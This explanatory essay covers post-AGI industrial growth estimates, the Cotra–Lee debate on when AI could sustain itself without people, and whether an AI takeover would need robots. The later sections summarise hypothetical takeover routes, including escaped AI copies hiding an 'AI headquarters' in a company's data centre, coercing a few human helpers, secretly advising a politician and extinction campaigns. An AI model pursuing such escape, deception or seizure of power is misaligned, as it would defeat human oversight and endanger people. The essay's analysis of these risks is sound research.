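Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect from learning curves, which show how costs fall as an industry gains experience. In hardware industries, costs halve after production has doubled 1 to 2.5 times. Energy industries need 2 to 10 doublings, and the economy as a whole needs about three, though those three are doublings of research spending instead of production. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

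Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and that the first three take a year each.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64-fold |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512-fold |
| 10 to 12 | 6 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096-fold |

Each group of three takes half as long as the group before, so the total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years, which adds up to six. The model therefore has infinitely many robots after six years. Since that is impossible, some physical limit must slow growth before then.

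Davidson and Hadshar think energy would be the limit. They suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each would run on 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots. When they wrote, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. By the end, the number would double every few days in their cautious case, every few hours in the middle one and in less than a second in the most aggressive.

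A doubling time under a second suggests that the curve has been extended too far. Counting from today's few humanoids also exaggerates how much room there is to learn, because the industries that supply robots are already large. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply roughly 6,000 terawatts, based on figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. That is about 330 times current use, or only eight or nine doublings. In the table, growth would reach this limit during the third group, when output is doubling every three months.

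Learning curves for robots are also a weak guide to the economy as a whole. By Binder's figures, even free robots would hardly increase the maximum growth rate. To double it, engineers would have to make steelworks, power stations and machine tools cheaper as well. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the maximum growth rate the US economy could have reached with free labor has fallen by more than half since 1947, because companies replaced workers with more and more equipment. Engineers who no longer needed to save labor could work toward a different goal, but past progress is poor evidence that growth would speed up automatically.

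As an outer limit, Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, because animals with brains and complicated bodies can. Fruit fly populations can double in about a day and rat populations in about six weeks. Some readers replied that a superintelligence could outdo evolution and go even faster. But fruit flies grow on rotting fruit, which already contains most of what they need in usable form, whereas a robot factory has to start with ore. The comparison shows that matter can reorganize itself very quickly, but not that an economy with mines and chip plants could.

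Small size is part of the reason flies reproduce so fast, and the argument for a nanotechnology stage is that smaller machines could also copy themselves faster. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* sketched a machine shop that could copy itself in about a year with human workers. Nobody has built such a shop at any size, but in the engineer's sketch, running it around the clock, using lighter equipment and making everything five times smaller would cut the time to about five weeks. Most of the processes would run five times faster at a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors wouldn't.

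### Better methods and longer waits

The yearly doubling assumes the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed for expensive human workers. An automated mine wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department. Lighter machines that wear out sooner would also make sense, because if output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all its life. And since robot labor would cost about 8% of a human wage, some older methods that used many workers and little equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, would become attractive again.

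With all these changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings on offices are fairly certain, but those from lighter machines and old methods are much less certain. For example, to calculate with the old tables, Binder has to assume that a ton of output from an old industry is as good as a ton from a new one.

Construction delays become more costly as growth gets faster. If capital would grow at rate r without delays, and everything takes T years to build, the actual rate g satisfies

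g = r × e^(−gT)

If new capital takes six months to start producing, a growth rate of 0.6 a year falls to 0.47, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to about 18. A rate of 2 a year falls to 1.13, and the doubling time rises from about four months to more than seven. Further increases in the machines' productivity then speed up growth less and less, because so much capital is tied up in unfinished buildings. Robots could shorten construction by working day and night, but a new chip plant would still take time to reach good yields.

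### Metals and fuel

Rapid growth would use up the best ores first. People have mined about 800 million tons of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's capital would take about that much again, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. The typical ore would then contain 0.37% copper, down from 0.5% now and 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, it would be about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes hundreds of times more energy.

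Aluminum, the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most wires and motors if they are made a little larger. Iron, which a growing economy needs most, is also plentiful. Binder estimates that worse ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Robots have a more specific problem with dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths that nobody wants. Robots could use motors with ordinary magnets instead, but those magnets store about a tenth as much energy, so the robots would have to be heavier or weaker.

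Oil is the one resource that would clearly run out. Binder estimates that doubling the economy with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain, and that growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. There is enough coal for much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. These estimates come from appendices that Binder wrote with a lot of help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text, but a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion that a fivefold increase would take more oil than remains.

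### Energy that has to build itself

An economy without fossil fuels would run mostly on solar or nuclear power, and both need a lot of capital. Binder finds that, at present costs, such an economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than to one.

The time an industry takes to reproduce its own equipment limits how fast it can grow. A solar industry that needs 1.6 years of its own output to replace its equipment can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.6, or about 63% a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, switching from fossil fuels to solar panels cuts the maximum growth rate of an economy with streamlined factories from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, which raises its doubling time from 7 months to 17.

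Today's panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them partly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a panel designed to last only one year, a thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. With batteries made from iron ore and power lines 1,000 kilometers long, it could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After allowing for the factories and the time it takes to build them, Binder finds that the energy supply could double about every 16 days.

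This limit applies only to energy, and some of the technology isn't ready. The batteries, for instance, need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Other industries would also limit growth. If energy were free but everything else worked as it does now, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the economy would have to wait for machine tools and steel.

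### Chips could be the exception

Binder answers the objection about chips least fully. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubts that the most advanced chip plants could double every year, because they depend on long chains of specialized suppliers and extra money may not shorten the wait for their equipment. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could start building plants early enough to make up for the delays.

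That answer works for an economy that has already reorganized itself. It is weaker during the first few doublings, because money can't immediately buy machines that only a few companies know how to make. The input-output tables also treat everything an industry makes as interchangeable, so a dollar's worth of simple chips counts the same as a dollar's worth of the best ones. Binder concedes that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry.

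The number of chips the robots would need is also uncertain. Binder assumes that a computer needs about a quadrillion operations per second to match a human brain, but the plausible range for the estimate behind that figure spans a factor of 10,000. Binder agrees that chips could slow growth considerably if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power, though probably not for long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

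### Who would want the output

No society reinvests all its output. If the automated economy reinvested half, it would double every 20 months, according to Binder. A standard economic model of how much people save gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, accounting for delays and mining costs, if plants run at the emergency level.

One reader asked why anyone would keep building, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Consumer demand could sustain the first few doublings, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, Binder expects competition to drive growth, because a country or company that reinvested less would soon fall far behind its rivals. Two countries that agreed not to race could stop expanding much earlier.

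Governments could also ban the robots or limit where companies build. Binder thinks this would only slow growth, since the profits would be enormous and the factories could go to whichever country allowed them. The input-output tables can't support this prediction about politics. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is.

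## When AI could sustain itself without people

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy in which machines do every job, so that economy could continue even if everyone in it died. In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Cotra wanted a milestone that was harder to water down than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some commentators were saying that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was already AGI, but hardly anyone would have said that it could sustain itself without people.

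### What the machines would have to do

First, the AI would have to keep its electricity supply running. Robots would need to repair power lines, service power stations and maintain data centers, because all of these wear out.

The AI could at first make more copies of itself by improving its software so that more of them fit on the same chips. Those improvements would eventually run out. Machines would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print microscopic patterns using light. They would also have to build new data centers and power stations, and replace the lithography machines as they wear out.

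To keep growing for long, the AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take new science and that the hardware might eventually look nothing like today's. But AI could outlive humanity without doing all of this. A population of AI systems that replaced its worn-out chips and never grew would fail Cotra's test but could still survive for a very long time.

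### Having the ability and having the machines in place

AI could have all the necessary skills and still be unable to sustain itself without people. Suppose it could operate robots well enough to build and repair power stations, but utilities still employed people for that work. If everyone died, the AI would have to build robots and get them to the power stations before the grid failed. It might find a clever way to do this, but it would have to start with the robots that already existed.

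Cotra expects companies to close this gap quickly. AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers all want to produce faster and more cheaply, and they face less regulation than, say, hospitals. If one supplier moved slowly, an AI company could take over its work. Cotra therefore doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

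The argument is weaker for industries further from AI. A mine that sells only a little of its output to chipmakers has no special reason to hurry. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, raised this problem, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would solve it. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, because companies trained them on a broad range of material. If physical work follows the same pattern, nobody will have to design a separate machine for each obscure job.

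There may also be a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Cotra imagines robots doing most of the physical work while people still do odd jobs, with nobody knowing how hard those people would be to replace. The only conclusive test would be to remove the people and see whether AI could sustain itself, which nobody would want to do.

### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

In her debate with Lee, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in her January post that it might take only five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

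Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI could do all the necessary thinking within ten years, so the two disagree mostly about physical work. After somebody builds a robot that can do whatever a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

One of Lee's examples is Starship, a company that makes small delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he watched them carry lunches around George Mason University at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering to become reliable, that people had to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable. His other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Ten years ago, its software handled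 about 99% of situations correctly. Reaching 99.99% meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and it was very hard to predict how long that would take.

Cotra asked whether forecasters should extrapolate robot production, as they do for solar panels, once everyone agrees that the robots' bodies are good enough. Lee accepted extrapolation for production and cost but not for repairs. If a motor in a robot's elbow wore out every week, few businesses would want such robots, no matter how many factories could make.

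Repairs matter even more for AI without people. Suppose a robot breaks down after 160 hours of work. If other robots need eight hours to fix it, including the time to make the spare part, the fleet spends 5% of its time on repairs. If they need 200 hours, the fleet can't keep itself running.

Lunch deliveries earn little, so Starship's slow growth is poor evidence about how fast companies would automate a chip plant. Waymo is a better precedent because it had plenty of money and a large market. But its cars share the road with pedestrians, whereas a robot in a closed plant puts few people at risk.

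Cotra and Lee also have different numbers of robots in mind, millions for Cotra and 100 million or more for Lee. Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. At that rate, Cotra's millions would take about a year to build. A billion would take at least a century unless production kept growing.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook. AI systems that had never worked in a chip plant might have just as much trouble restarting one.

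Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because they can make money by automating the specialists' work. She adds that AI may become so good at learning from textbooks and experiments that it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and work out the rest.

An economist writing in Taipei Times (2024) reports research finding that what chipmakers learn through practice belongs more to the company than to any one generation of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, can apply its experience to new technologies and to new plants abroad. This suggests that an AI that had spent years working throughout TSMC could apply much of what it learned there at other plants. But workers at the new plants learn from people who already know the work. An AI without that help would be in much the same position as the survivors in Lee's story,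 so a lot depends on whether companies bring AI into their plants while the experts are still there.

Some of the experts' work would be easy for AI to observe. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an insider's account, describes how engineers trace a fault. If a chip's threshold voltage (the voltage at which its transistors switch on) is wrong, the cause is probably in one or two machines that work on the gate oxide layer. Engineers search those machines' signals and repair history. An AI could do this from a data center if the repair history was complete.

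### How far chip plants have automated

Chip plants already need few people to move and process wafers. SEMI, an industry association, says full automation is normal in plants that make chips but only beginning in plants that assemble, test and package them.

At Samsung's chip factories, machines do much of the work of moving wafers, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*. The company has set up a robotics team, which plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. The team will probably begin with preventive maintenance (inspecting, cleaning and replacing parts before they fail), according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

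The chip industry expects automating maintenance to be slow. In the summer of 2025, three industry groups surveyed 79 people from companies such as Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automating preventive maintenance to take 8.2 years, or until late 2033, and about half said ten years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. Each machine has a different layout, so a robot that can reach the parts in one may not reach them in another. Equipment makers store data in different formats, staff still write down many repairs by hand, and most plants pack and move spare parts manually.

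Samsung wants complete automation by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage*. With the first robots due in 2028, that leaves about two years for work that people surveyed in the industry expect to take much longer. They may have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they know the machines, and it is easy for a company to announce a target.

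Robots have so far done best at work that doesn't involve taking anything apart. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots in the service area beneath its production floor in Singapore. The robots made more than 90,000 inspections in about seven months and completed 99% of their missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). GlobalFoundries will start testing the humanoid Atlas in early 2027, partly to learn which jobs it can do. The rival chipmakers Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly also working on common charging standards for mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

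Lee isn't sure that companies would gain much from replacing the remaining workers, because they would save only a few thousand salaries and the machines might not run any faster. Cotra expects the gain to come from building more plants. TSMC already struggles to meet the demand for AI chips, and American plants can't find enough trained staff.

Lee suspects that the United States lacks the Taiwanese experts' unwritten knowledge. Industry Today's *TSMC's Arizona Lesson for Manufacturers* points to workplace habits instead, since TSMC's American staff already had the technical skills. It quotes TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who observed that when a machine breaks at one in the morning, someone in Taiwan fixes it by two, but someone in America fixes it the next day. If the article is right, a robot that knew no more than an American technician would still be valuable because it could work all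 night.

Chip plants are clean, orderly and well funded, so they should be among the easier places to use robots. If their maintenance still needs people until late 2033, slower industries would have only two or three years to catch up for Cotra's ten-year forecast to hold.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to keep using people even when robots are very good. A machine bolted to the factory floor costs less than a humanoid robot and breaks down less often. It can do perhaps 95% to 99% of a job, and people can do the rest, such as bringing it parts, repairing it or unloading a self-driving truck. Companies have little reason to automate these remaining tasks as long as this arrangement is the cheapest.

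The remaining tasks are also spread across many sites. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a building to connect one, or clear a fault at a mine in Chile. Companies would need about 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks to keep one person on hand around the clock at each of 10,000 such sites, even if each person had almost nothing to do.

This is a good reason to expect people to stay in the supply chain for a long time, but a weaker reason to think AI couldn't manage without them. A company may pay someone to carry boxes because a humanoid robot costs more, but if there were nobody left to hire, the expensive robot could do the job. An economy that was 99% automated might therefore be closer to self-sufficient than it looked, as long as it had enough spare general-purpose robots and they could do the remaining 1% of the work.

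### Counting the people AI needs

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks the number of people needed to keep a given population of AI systems running may be a more useful measure for policy. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. TSMC employs a little over 83,000 people, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, so if her guess is right, nearly all the people AI depends on work elsewhere, for example in power stations, mines and companies that make factory equipment.

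The number of people doing this work would fall slowly at first. If it is 30 million now, automating 99% of the work would still leave 300,000. To get down to 3,000, companies would have to automate 99.99%, and the step from 99% to 99.99% proved very unpredictable for Waymo.

If AI had all the technical knowledge and directed the work, almost any healthy adult could stand in for a specialist. Lee thinks AI could, in theory, run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they would refuse. Jeff Kaufman expects a milder form of this much sooner. *Teleoperated Humans* (Kaufman, 2026) compares it to driving with satellite navigation, where the software chooses the route and the driver handles the pedals and the traffic.

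An AI that depended on millions of people would need most of a functioning society. The workers would need food, housing and doctors, and if enough of them stopped working, the AI would eventually stop too. A few thousand people could live at a small number of sites and would be much easier to pay, persuade or threaten. Cotra thinks that if an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, takeover scenarios that rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers would become much more plausible. She can imagine this happening soon, with millions of robots and only thousands of people doing the work robots can't, while Lee thinks the scattered jobs alone would require far more people.

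To track the number, Cotra wants a detailed map of the AI supply chain that lists the people, machines and power stations at each step and records which tasks people still do. If her forecast is right, the human share of those tasks should shrink noticeably over the next few years. She would also like to see robot hands and general-purpose robot software improve.

Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He focuses on humanoids because they could take over the odd jobs that specialized machines don't do. If robots in general improved quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

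Shipments of humanoid robots rose rapidly in 2026, but most buyers still weren't using them for ordinary jobs. Until most buyers do, rising shipments are a poor measure of how many workers AI can do without.

### Skipping robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without building a robot workforce. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI in a data center could direct people and robots to run laboratory experiments until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

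Another reason for Lee's doubts is that engineers don't know how to make steel and plastic heal like a cut finger. He compares this to flight, where airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. If robots need some of the body's special abilities, engineers may have to develop an entirely different technology, which he thinks could take decades.

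Bacteria show that very small machines can copy themselves within hours from common materials. But Cotra's machines would also have to keep an AI running, either by powering the existing chips and replacing them as they failed or by doing the computing themselves, and no organism provides a working model for that. She thinks nobody can confidently give this path a very low probability. If she is right, figures for robot production deserve less weight, because this path would hardly show up in them.

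### Cotra's later milestones

In April 2026 Cotra put dates on a more detailed set of milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how much output an industry would lose if everyone working in it left. So far the answer has always been all of it, since a combine harvester doesn't bring in a harvest by itself. She names three later stages:

- Adequacy: machines can produce at least something without people.
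- Parity: taking away the AI would reduce output more than taking away the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this point, because a human partner only wastes a computer's time.

Cotra applies all three to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip plants, their suppliers and power stations. Adequacy in production is slightly easier to reach than self-sufficiency. If machines working alone made ten chips for every hundred that wore out, production would be adequate, but the AI population would shrink.

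Her forecast depends on AI reaching supremacy in research first. She expects such AI to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Reaching the production milestones would then mostly require making enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she expected AI to be better than the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, AI-run machines could be making more AI.

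Ryan Greenblatt has forecast similar milestones, and Redwood Research gives both sets of dates. Erdil's date comes from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in fighting wars | Late 2034 |
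| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 |

The gap between the median dates for two milestones overstates the likely wait between them. Each milestone could come very late, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median further out. Cotra's median dates for parity in research and in production are two and a half years apart, but if research reached parity in 2030, she would probably expect production to follow in less time than that.

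Cotra's dates don't quite fit together. In the debate with Lee, she spoke of a "10-year 50% forecast" for self-sufficient AI, which points to about 2036. But her median for parity is mid-2032, and production has to reach adequacy before parity, so her median for adequacy should be even earlier. The forecasts are probably uncertain by at least the gap between these dates.

Erdil has moved closer to Cotra since April 2025, when his median for remote work alone was around 2045. He also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

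## Whether an AI takeover would need robots

If Lee is right, AI will depend on people until about 2076. How much that would protect them depends on what kind of takeover an AI attempted. Three outcomes have very different physical requirements:

- Control over human institutions: governments, armies and companies keep running with people in most of the jobs, but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take that power back.
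- Control by force: AI systems can defeat anyone who resists, using either machines or human soldiers.
- Human extinction: everyone dies, and an AI that wants to outlast them has to do all their work.

People who disagree about whether an AI takeover would need robots often have different outcomes in mind. An AI could control institutions with little more than computers and a network connection. To rule by force, it would also need weapons, fuel, spare parts and the labor to transport them. It would need to replace human labor completely only if humans went extinct and it was to survive afterward.

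### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that the AI would probably doom itself as well. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI runs on chips and electricity, and people maintain both.
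2. Killing those people, or fighting a war that wrecked their industries, would end the maintenance.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
4. Such an AI will therefore hold back until machines can replace the people.

By AI Impacts' figures the chips last five to seven years, and the power would fail much sooner.

Even with good robot hands, an AI that had never done the missing jobs would risk its future on untested skills. It could practice first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice practice such as running a chip plant far more easily than they would notice a lie about its goals.

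But people would worry about an AI running a chip plant only if they hadn't asked it to. If Samsung succeeds in automating its plants, AI will openly gain experience running them, and Samsung will pay for it.

The argument also assumes a patient and competent AI. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee. Taking over the world wouldn't help unless the AI could do it in less than five minutes. According to the paper, many takeover plans would probably need a lot of patience. AI Impacts adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. These points are reassuring about most short-sighted systems, but not about an AI that overestimates its own abilities, or one that wants to do harm and doesn't mind dying.

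An AI might also survive on much less than a whole economy. After the grid failed, a small group of robots could connect some chips to solar panels, collect more chips from abandoned data centers and spend decades rebuilding industry. If each chip lasted five to seven years in use and unused chips kept well in storage, running a tenth of them at a time would give the robots 50 to 70 years.

The salvage plan might need hundreds of robots instead of millions. Each would have to be very good, though, because the group would have to repair its own members and build new ones from scrap.

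The argument that an AI takeover would need robots is strong for a takeover that kills everyone, at least if the AI plans to survive. It is weaker for control by force, because although a long war could destroy the chip plants, a quick coup or a threat that nobody dares to test would leave them standing. The argument doesn't apply to control over institutions, because people would still do the maintenance.

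### Working through people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* compares an AI without a body to the crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for help. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised, though the model hadn't been trying to win supporters. Another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

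Going to a parade is easy and safe, so these examples are weak evidence that AI could recruit people for something dangerous. AI Impacts argues that the workers who keep AI running are spread across the world, and that an AI would find it much harder to win over all of them than to win over a small group of its own choosing.

An AI could control institutions without winning over the people who work in them, as long as they kept going to work. A police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen makes the arrest without asking who, or what, put it there. A technician at a power station does the same job whoever advises the company's directors. Some dictators have ruled for decades while relying on others to grow their country's food. An AI could likewise rule the workers it depended on, but it would have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

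Workers could refuse to serve an AI, as Lee hopes they would, but first they would have to know that it was in charge.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would eventually want its own industry. They argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that it could use human computers, factories and laboratories until it had built something better. On this view, the AI could become self-sufficient after the takeover, and the people who had lost control would help build its industry.

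### A few helpers and a laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a superintelligence might not need robots. It might be able to start developing its own technology with just a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues that self-copying microscopic machines would suit an attacker well. He says an AI could develop them in secret within weeks, strike everywhere at once and then manage without people. Ordinary robot factories take longer to build, and an enemy could spot and bomb them before they were finished.

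The laboratory route conflates building a weapon, which has to work only once, with the much harder task of replacing human industry, which has to keep working for years. Helpers in a laboratory might give an AI a weapon long before they could give it a replacement for industry, and the AI would then be able to kill everyone but not to survive. Turchin considers using living organisms as workers, but doesn't think an AI's own computing could move into them, so the AI would still need chips.

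Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilization, and that a superintelligence would be much cleverer and start with modern industry. The comparison supports the claim that an AI could eventually build its own industry. But humans took tens of thousands of years, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI would need weeks or decades. The time needed depends on how many physical experiments the new technology would take, which nobody knows.

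### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI takeover wouldn't require superintelligence either. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AI systems that are about as capable as skilled people and all want to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would want to.

His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains the first AI able to do anything a remote worker can. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for

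10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

This is about 300 million years, so the company could instead run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky compares AIs without robot bodies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. We would presumably be worried about those people, even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

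We could, however, switch the copies off. Karnofsky thinks they would prepare for this by acquiring what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent it in their own names, in return for money or a promise of good treatment later. Or the copies could secretly use a company's data center as the headquarters while making the company think it was doing its normal work. Once the site had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

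If only 1% of the copies escaped, there would still be about three million of them. Like human office workers, they could make money, write software and design weapons, but somebody would still have to build the weapons. Karnofsky's argument shows how an AI could begin a takeover without robots, but he expects it to set up robots along the way to manufacture military equipment. More copies would help it plan a factory but wouldn't shorten the months of construction much. It could avoid the wait by seizing control of machines that people had already built, if there were enough of them.

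The plan also depends on the copies working together. Karnofsky argues that rival AI systems wouldn't keep each other in check if they all preferred one another's goals to ours. That is true, but it is a large assumption that they all would. If even a few systems reported what the others were doing, a headquarters would be much harder to hide.

Running fewer AI copies wouldn't necessarily be safer. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of computers and hardly any AI as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In such a world, one escaped system could copy itself widely with little competition.

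### Extinction with robots but no nanotechnology

Many people find superintelligence and nanotechnology hard to believe in, so Turchin asks whether AI could kill everyone in a world where both are impossible. He thinks it could, in three steps:

1. AI gains power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician who wins an election.
2. It has robots build more robots there until it no longer needs people.
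3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological and nuclear weapons, and uses drones against the survivors.

Turchin argues that an AI could kill everyone and keep the planet only if it had robots that can work without people. Without such robots, it could rule by enslaving people, or it could kill everyone and itself.

The robot build-up is the least convincing step. Turchin guesses it might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. But he also says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy. In Binder's model, even an emergency effort takes more than two years just to double the energy supply. During that time, other countries could discover the project and attack it. Turchin also notes that the delay could let other AI systems take over other countries.

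Still, the AI might not have to hide very much. Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and nobody proposes bombing their factories. A country that built millions of robots would look like a successful exporter. Satellite images wouldn't show who controlled the robots, which would be the real reason for suspicion.

### Why extinction might come much later

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, and two colleagues studied how AI might wipe out humanity. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, but not impossible.

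Survivors are the main obstacle. The team concluded that even a nuclear war using every warhead in the world would probably leave some people alive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To finish the job, an AI would have to keep acting against isolated communities after society had collapsed. The team decided that it would need four things:

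- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

The AI would need people's help before the attack but not afterwards. This supports the argument that a takeover would need robots, since a robot workforce would be the obvious way to manage without people.

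A lack of robots may only delay a takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take as long as it liked to build whatever it lacked, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it. Its weak point is assuming that the loss would be permanent, since people would have some chance of regaining control while they still ran the power stations.

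An AI that had taken over might also let people live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial growth. An AI that covered the Earth with factories and power plants could make it uninhabitable even if killing people was not a goal. Robots could therefore make extinction more likely both by letting AI operate without people and by building the industry that destroys the environment people need.

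Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might do it. He puts the chance that an AI would care at least that much at around 85%. One reader put it at no more than 10% to 15%. There is little evidence for either figure, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

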